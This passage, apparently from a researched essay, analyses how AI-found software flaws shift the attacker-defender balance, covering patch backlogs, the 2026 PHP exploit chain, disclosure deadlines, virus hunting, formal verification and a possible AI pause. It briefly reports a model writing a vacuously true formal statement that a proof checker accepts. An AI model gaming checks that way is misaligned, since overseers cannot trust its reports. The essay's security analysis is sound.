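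Even in that model, it matters whether attackers or defenders get a new tool first. Suppose the tool makes every flaw ten times easier to find. An attacker who uses it on software that defenders have tested only with older tools will find flaws ten times faster than before. The attacker's rate returns to its old level only when defenders have repeated all their testing with the new tool. The danger is therefore greatest right after the tool arrives, which is the best argument for giving it to defenders first.

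Both models treat the defenders as a single party that keeps working. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence, and that many are slow to do so. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, is more hopeful. It objects to the picture of a race for randomly scattered flaws because organisations can help defenders manage complexity, for instance by checking for common errors before they release a product.

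Attackers have another advantage, which neither model includes. The essay *Vulnerability Finding* points out that they mind false alarms less than developers do, because turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit is already part of their job. A developer who receives 50 useless reports for every good one may stop reading them.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, since the goal either way is to help defenders more than attackers. That is reasonable for research policy, but a company deciding whether to release a hacking tool needs some idea of whom it would help. Which side has the advantage may also differ between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, where countermeasures are much slower than software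 patches.

### Finding is not fixing

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, the attacker is left with A × (1 − f × D/N). For example, if both sides find all 100 flaws and defenders fix 40% of them, the attacker has 60 to use. Whenever f is below one half, extra searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker and never starts to favour the defender.

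Far fewer than half of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, had been fixed when the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is about 4% fixed. VulnCheck's review was critical of the project, and the share should rise as maintainers work through the reports. Some of the remaining flaws may be too minor to interest an attacker, but thousands evidently stayed open for some time after discovery.

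OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, had a similar gap when it began in June 2026. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits had used GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 projects and found hundreds of security issues, but had merged only dozens of patches. Because the models still produced many false alarms, people checked every finding before it reached a maintainer. They reproduced the problem, removed duplicates, reassessed the severity and often wrote the patch. This is slow, but it saves maintainers work they don't have time to do.

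Anderson foresaw the problem in 2001, when he joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many reports that it would block his messages. *Vulnerability Finding* lists an April 2026 headline about HackerOne pausing bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) because of an "AI-led remediation crisis".

A patch also has to reach the machines that need it, and Anthropic expected that to take months for the EDK II firmware flaw. For PHP, most of the delay came before the patch was ready.

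### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Many websites run PHP on their servers to assemble each page before sending it to a visitor. One of the two flaws first came up in an outside security audit in 2024. PHP's developers disagreed about how to fix it, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Some options would have broken existing software or required changes to a huge number of extensions. Nobody knew a way to use the flaw to run code on a server, so the work stalled and restarted for months. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, later called this "a structural failure".

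So people had noticed the mistake but hadn't recognised how dangerous it was. Exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", according to researchers at the security company Wiz quoted in Sabin's (2026) *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. AI helped people find that chain. In 2026 PHP joined Patch the Planet, which gave it access to OpenAI's restricted security models, and the security firm Calif began an audit. AI-assisted researchers needed only two weeks to turn the old bug into working exploits, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

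Calif reported the flaws on August 11. An attacker could use them to take control of a server without a password. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them in their own audits, which is another sign that searchers with good AI tools tend to find the same flaws.

*Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) is an interview with a security engineer who worked on a fix for PHP that took 71 days. The same mistake could appear in many places, and missing one would have meant another emergency release. PHP's developers publish only source code, so the fix also had to go through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others who package PHP for users. The team helped adapt it for old, unsupported versions of PHP. It also gave details to firewall companies such as Cloudflare, so they could block attacks on sites that were slow to update.

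All of this had to stay secret, and it did until about two days before the release, when rumours appeared on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. A forum user who didn't know about the restrictions also broke the secrecy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP's developers moved the announcement forward by a day, but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

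Early on October 21, the software company Chainguard released its patched version more than six hours before everyone else. This protected its own customers but let attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting for a patch. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of exploits justified the decision. Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) argues that those reports are unconvincing, but InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. That gives Chainguard's argument some support in hindsight, though one attempt doesn't prove that anyone had a working exploit.

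The official patches came out later that day. Governments from the United States to Japan told website owners to install them or consider going offline, and hundreds of sites went offline, including some of Wikipedia's services. Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaws, and Booth (2026) reports in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that such attempts surged. Many of the supposed exploits on social media were useless, and several worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

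By October 22, many organisations had reduced the risk and avoided serious damage, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). But anyone who hadn't updated was still exposed. Greig reports that the security group Cisco Talos estimated roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that PHP's developers no longer maintain.

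OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates support this, since Calif's report came 67 days before the first attack attempt that Amazon recorded. But the fix took 71 days to prepare, four days longer than that lead. If the rumours had started in September, attackers could have had weeks before a patch existed.

### How many new flaws do attackers use?

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of new flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If AI were mainly helping attackers, we might expect that share to grow.

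A steady share means that attackers are using about twice as many flaws. At 1.4%, the roughly 48,000 flaws published in 2025 would include about 670 that attackers used, and 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400. If AI had only added harmless flaws to the records, the number of exploited flaws would have stayed the same and the share would have fallen to about 0.7%.

These figures could understate or overstate the harm. Attackers have had less time to use recently published flaws, so the share for 2026 may still rise. The share also includes only detected attacks on recorded flaws, and *Vulnerability Finding* expects more flaws to end up in private collections with no public record. On the other hand, two exploited flaws don't necessarily do twice as much harm as one, because criminals can attack only so many targets and may just be switching between flaws.

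It is harder to tell how often attackers use zero-days that AI found for them. An exploit in a server's log looks the same whether a person or a model discovered the flaw. The attempt that Amazon recorded involved flaws that AI had helped to find, but the attacker could have learned about them from a leak. No one has shown that the thief who exploited one of the smart contract flaws from Anthropic's 2025 tests used AI, either. Security experts called the wave of attacks around the PHP emergency "Black October". Scribner's account includes data leaks and break-ins at companies, but doesn't trace any of them to a zero-day that an attacker found with AI.

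### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give defenders the strongest models first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small number of companies as part of its work with the US government (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards*, 2026). It also set up two levels of access for security work. One, Daybreak Blue, offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol (The Hacker News, 2026). The other, Daybreak Red, came up again in August when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses security researchers' requests far less often.

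Before anyone else had access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI used it to search for flaws. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to escape a layer of the browser's protection. Google had patched the problem by mid-July, several weeks before the model's launch. A short head start was enough because Chrome is one company's browser and updates itself on most computers.

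By one measure, Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview in finding bugs lasted about two months. In June, Axios reported that some models anyone could download were finding them about as well. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's lead in writing exploits may have been longer, since Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend.

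The developers of PHP needed more than two months to fix its flaws, even with paid staff and help from some of the world's best security companies. A volunteer who maintains a small project alone would probably need longer. A two-month head start can therefore protect software whose makers can quickly find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes. For much other software, defenders would mainly learn from it how much work they have.

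Restricted access also leaves people out. Patch the Planet began with well-known projects such as curl, Python and Go, a sensible choice because many other programs depend on them. But *Vulnerability Finding* points out that most software has never had as much attention, so it may have more flaws that are easy to find. Companies outside the United States may depend on American export decisions for access. Organisations that run old software are in an even worse position, because even with a better model they may have no patch to install.

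An AI company also cannot decide who gets similar abilities from elsewhere. AI tools for finding flaws are emerging in both the United States and China, according to an article by Melissa Hathaway whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026).

### How long should a finder keep quiet?

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives makers 90 days to produce a fix. If they meet the deadline, it waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users have time to install the fix.

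Deadlines exist because makers may otherwise leave flaws unfixed. Anderson recalls giving one company nine months, which it spent arguing about which department was to blame. He also cites a 1980s study that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them.

AI makes it harder to choose a good disclosure deadline. If several teams with similar models are likely to find the same flaw, keeping it secret for 90 days is riskier than it used to be, which is a reason to shorten the deadline. But maintainers who suddenly receive hundreds of valid reports need more time to fix them. PHP's developers would have met a 90-day deadline with 19 days to spare but missed a 60-day one, and publishing the flaws after 60 days would have exposed millions of servers with no patch available.

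Withholding a flaw's details for an extra 30 days while users install the patch is becoming much less useful. The delay protects users only if attackers can't work out the details from the patch, and AI can now turn some patches into exploits within hours. This makes it more important that everyone gets a fix at the same time. Sending rules to firewall companies in advance, as PHP's team did, also protects some of the people who install the fix late.

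These arrangements depend on someone reporting the flaw. *Vulnerability Finding* warns that if flaws go into private collections instead, a company that promises to fix them within a set time will have no date to count from.

Hathaway argues that governments, software makers and infrastructure operators must coordinate disclosure, both nationally and internationally. More coordination might have prevented some of the confusion over PHP, though it would also have meant telling more people the secret. Governments also have a conflict of interest. Anderson describes the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have just found a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. He adds that the temptation to keep quiet is even greater for small countries, which have fewer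 citizens to protect and more foreigners to attack.

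## How can anyone prepare for vulnerabilities they cannot name?

Even someone who only wants to protect people can have good reason to keep quiet about a flaw, or not to look for it. Searching for a flaw may be the only way to fix it in time, but it may also reveal the flaw to attackers. Some defences avoid this dilemma because they work whatever the flaw is, though they tend to be slow or expensive and each has gaps.

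### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the dangers of spreading true information into several types, listed in *Types of information hazards*. A data hazard is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, and an attention hazard comes from drawing people's attention to facts that are already public.

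Secrecy works better for data than for ideas. Microsoft's team could announce that DNA screening had a gap while withholding the sequences that got through it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria couldn't withhold the idea, because they had to describe it to warn anyone.

### The hunt for unknown animal viruses

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to find unknown viruses in animals before they infected people. Washington State University (WSU, 2021), which led the project, planned to collect over 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, in up to 12 countries. It expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses in three families, including those of Ebola and COVID-19. Researchers would then assess which viruses could infect people, and would sequence the genomes of the most dangerous ones.

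The case for the project is that more than 70% of viral outbreaks in people start in animals, so a catalogue of animal viruses might give doctors a head start. *Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses* argues that a larger catalogue would help laboratories identify the cause of an outbreak sooner. The larger catalogue would have cost $1.2 billion over ten years, which *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects* describes as small compared with the economic losses from a pandemic.

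Critics feared that the search could itself start a pandemic if someone caught a virus while collecting samples or a virus escaped from a laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* reports that, according to the project's proposal, researchers could do over 80% of the work of characterising a new virus without isolating it. That would make accidents less likely, but someone might still use the published results to build a virus.

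Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered this danger serious. According to *The pandemic threat of DEEP VZN*, he estimated that tens of thousands of people could already build a virus from its genome. Attackers can't easily test which of thousands of viruses would spread among people, but the project would have done much of that work for them by producing a ranked list.

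In December 2021, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID to end the project. BMJ Group reports that USAID told Senate aides in July 2023 that it was shutting the project down, and later cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming." That explanation doesn't make clear whether the agency thought the risks were high or the benefits low.

Scientists still disagree about the benefits of searching for unknown viruses in animals. In *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?*, Aatresh and Lipsitch examined whether such searches identify the viruses behind human outbreaks and speed up vaccine development, and were doubtful. In *The value of virological research in wildlife*, Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026) reply that vaccines are a poor measure of what virus discovery contributes to preparedness,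 and that the criticism overlooks the benefits of basic research.

The costs suggest that developing vaccines was a bigger bottleneck than finding viruses. At $125 million for 10,000 viruses, each discovery would have cost about $12,500. Gouglas and colleagues estimated in 2018 that taking one vaccine candidate through early trials costs at least $31 million, even if nothing fails. Doing that for 1% of the viruses would have cost at least $3.1 billion.

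### When does searching help?

A software flaw usually has a fix, and a rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an attacker has a probability q of finding a flaw if no defender looks for it. If a defender finds it first, the secret gets out before the fix is ready with probability s. Otherwise the defender publishes the fix, attackers learn of the flaw from it, and a share u of systems stays unprotected. If attackers use every flaw they learn about, searching lowers the expected share of exposed systems only when

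q > s + (1 − s) × u

Here are three made-up cases in which q is 30% and s is 5%:

| What has the flaw | Share left unprotected (u) | Expected exposure without a search | Expected exposure after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Server software that half its users never update | 50% | 30% | 53% |
| People, if the flaw is a virus with no vaccine | 100% | 30% | 100% |

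So searching helps when a fix exists, the fix can reach most users quickly, and the finders can keep the flaw secret until then. DEEP VZN met none of these conditions for most of its viruses. It even chose partner countries partly for their commitment to share data.

Attackers ignore most published software flaws, so the second row is too pessimistic for minor ones. The answer also depends on q, the chance that attackers would find the flaw anyway. If q were 90% for the server flaw, searching would help even with half the users unprotected. AI probably raises q for software, which strengthens the case for searching there. For an animal virus, q should include the chance that it infects people naturally.

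People can sometimes guard against a vulnerability without removing it. Nobody has a vaccine against mirror bacteria, but people can protect themselves by not making any, so the public warning about them could help.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Programmers can prevent some flaws without finding them. Memory-safe languages such as Rust stop most programs from writing outside their own memory or using memory they have already released. Google began writing more of Android's new code in such languages, and the memory flaws reported in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google left most of Android's old code as it was, which took far less work than rewriting everything. These languages don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, and they don't protect old programs like EDK II until somebody rewrites them.

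Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, for every allowed input. Another program checks each step of the proof. This used to be too expensive for almost everyone. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covers about 8,700 lines of code and took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. Anthropic and Theorem turned the libraries' existing OSS-Fuzz tests into mathematical statements that no input would cause a crash or a memory error. Claude then proved these statements, but sometimes had to patch bugs in the libraries first. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic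 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. A proof of this kind could rule out a flaw like the one in FFmpeg, because it would cover every video, including the one with 65,536 slices.

Nobody has to read all of the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

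### What the proofs leave out

The 123 libraries are a small part of the world's software. The proofs apply to 239 entry points, about 3% of the roughly 7,000 on which Anthropic tests its models. They also assume that a program does only one thing at a time, so they would not cover flaws like the one o3 found in Linux, which requires two simultaneous connections. The programs they describe are compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program of a common type running on Linux.

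A program can also be unsafe without crashing. For example, a website's code may run without errors and still let anyone read a stranger's messages. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools rarely detect flaws like this because they break unwritten rules about how the software should behave. Proving that a program has no such flaws requires someone to write those rules down first.

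AI can mistranslate a claim into formal mathematics in ways that are easy to miss. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that was given the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement was true only because its condition could never be met, and a proof checker would accept it. Another AI system cited in the paper wrote formal statements that passed the software's basic checks 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% of its statements had the intended meaning.

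If a specification is much shorter than its proof, people can concentrate on checking the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That is still a lot to get right, and the tools can have flaws too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory flaw in the software that ran a verified program.

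Proofs like these would not have ruled out Spectre. A proof about a program relies on a description of the processor, and before 2018 such descriptions generally left out what an attacker could learn by timing the cache. Formal verification can rule out even flaws that nobody has imagined, but only if they would break a rule that somebody wrote down. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to say which properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

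### Limiting the damage

Since some flaws will get through, organisations can also try to limit the harm each one does. Separating systems can stop an attack on one from spreading to others. In June 2017 malware called NotPetya got into the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. NotPetya destroyed every copy of a directory that the company needed to rebuild its network, except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. A company can keep a disconnected copy on purpose, and that copy will survive whether or not anyone knew of the flaw.

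Separation takes up staff time every day, because people have to move data between systems by hand. It can also fail. The Stuxnet malware crossed into an Iranian nuclear facility's isolated network on USB sticks, with the help of four zero-days. Separating computers also does little about physical connections, like those that spread the Iberian blackout.

Variety in software should help because one flaw then affects fewer systems. Schneier expects more variety as people ask AI to write programs for a single user or task (*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, 2026). But different programs can contain the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. On 1,255 of a million tests, at least two versions failed, far more than expected if the failures were independent. If the same few AI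 models write most new software, shared mistakes may be even more common.

Manual controls let people keep working while they repair their computers. When ransomware hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in March 2019, staff ran many of its plants by hand, though the attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Manual controls work only as long as some employees remember how to use them, and they are too slow to help with failures that take seconds.

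Schneier also suggests that AI could examine incoming data and block attacks before they reach devices that nobody can patch. He expects attackers to respond by deceiving users or exploiting loopholes in the rules, which none of these technical measures would prevent.

### Defences against unknown diseases

In biology, some of the best general defences are physical. Filters catch particles by size, and ultraviolet light damages genetic material, so both would work on a virus nobody has seen before. They should also work on mirror bacteria, since neither depends on whether a molecule is left- or right-handed.

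In a simple model of airborne infection, the amount of virus a person breathes in is inversely proportional to the flow of clean air. If someone has a 20% chance of infection in a stuffy room, tripling the clean air cuts that chance to about 7%. Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms in 2021 and early 2022 and found at least 74% fewer COVID-19 infections among students in mechanically ventilated classrooms. The ventilated schools may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

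Clean air alone may not stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects two others, and 70% of infections happen in buildings where ventilation would prevent three quarters of them. Each person then infects 0.95 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If each person originally infects four, the same ventilation only lowers that to 1.9, and the outbreak keeps growing. Installing the ventilation in most public buildings would also take years.

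Respirators are faster to supply. A reusable one costs tens of dollars, lasts for months or longer, and can filter out more than 99% of fine particles if it fits well. A stockpile could keep nurses and power station staff at work in an epidemic. But neither respirators nor ventilation would help against a disease that spreads through food or insects, or one that kills crops.

Detecting a threat early leaves more time to respond. If infections double every four days, noticing a disease when 1 person in 10,000 has it instead of 1 in 100 gains about 27 days. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the government offered children extra vaccinations before anyone there was paralysed. Those scientists were looking for a known virus, but to find an unknown one, laboratories have to sequence everything in a sample and recognise what doesn't belong. They would probably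 miss mirror bacteria, because standard sequencing uses natural enzymes that can't read mirror DNA.

### Choosing the order of discovery

These defences take years to build, so it matters whether they arrive before the dangers. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, explores when it is practical to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, as Bostrom recommends. Funders can pay for defences or for safer substitutes for dangerous technologies. RNA vaccines, for example, don't need an engineered virus to carry them into the body, so developing them doesn't teach people how to make viruses that evade immunity.

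The main objection is that people can't predict a technology's effects well enough. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but hard to change by the time its harms are clear. Many technologies also help both attackers and defenders. For example, Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with general improvements, so holding back that ability alone would have been hard.

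There is little direct evidence that the policy works, because nobody can rerun history with the inventions in a different order. Funding a defence that turns out to be unnecessary wastes some money, while delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths. So funding defences is much easier to justify than delaying technologies. The policy would still miss dangers in technologies that everyone considers protective, such as the CrowdStrike software that caused the 2024 outage.

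### Should AI development slow down?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. Hidden vulnerabilities are one reason to reconsider a pause, because defenders can repair only a limited number of flaws at a time.

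If a new model makes 10,000 flaws easy for everyone to find and defenders fix 1,000 a month, fixing them all takes ten months. An average of 5,000 flaws are open during that time, so the total exposure is 50,000 flaw-months. If capability instead grows in five steps, two months apart, and each step exposes 2,000 flaws, defenders finish fixing each batch just before the next arrives. The total exposure is then 10,000 flaw-months, a fifth as much, with the same flaws and the same rate of repair.

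Delay would also give people time to install defences that don't depend on better AI, such as ventilation and post-quantum cryptography. This argument is strongest for biology, where developing a vaccine or constructing a building takes far longer than patching software.

One argument against delay is that the flaws already exist. Attackers may have known of some for years, as the hackers RAND studied had, so the calculation above is wrong to treat a flaw as safe until the new model arrives. Another is that defenders also need strong models. Without them, a few weeks of work would not have produced proofs for 123 libraries.

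If only some developers delay releasing their models, the result could be worse than if none did. Mythos Preview's lead in finding bugs lasted only about two months. If Anthropic had kept the model from everyone for six months, attackers might have had similar tools for the last four of those months, and defenders would have lost their head start.

Whether a limit would help therefore depends largely on whether it would bind everyone and whether defenders would use the time for repairs. Because repairs lag so far behind discoveries, a short pause that all the leading developers observed would probably have reduced the danger to software. A long pause is harder to justify, because defenders would increasingly need better tools while the old flaws stayed open. Even a perfectly enforced limit would not stop people from finding vulnerabilities without stronger AI, as Horn did by reading Intel's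 manuals.
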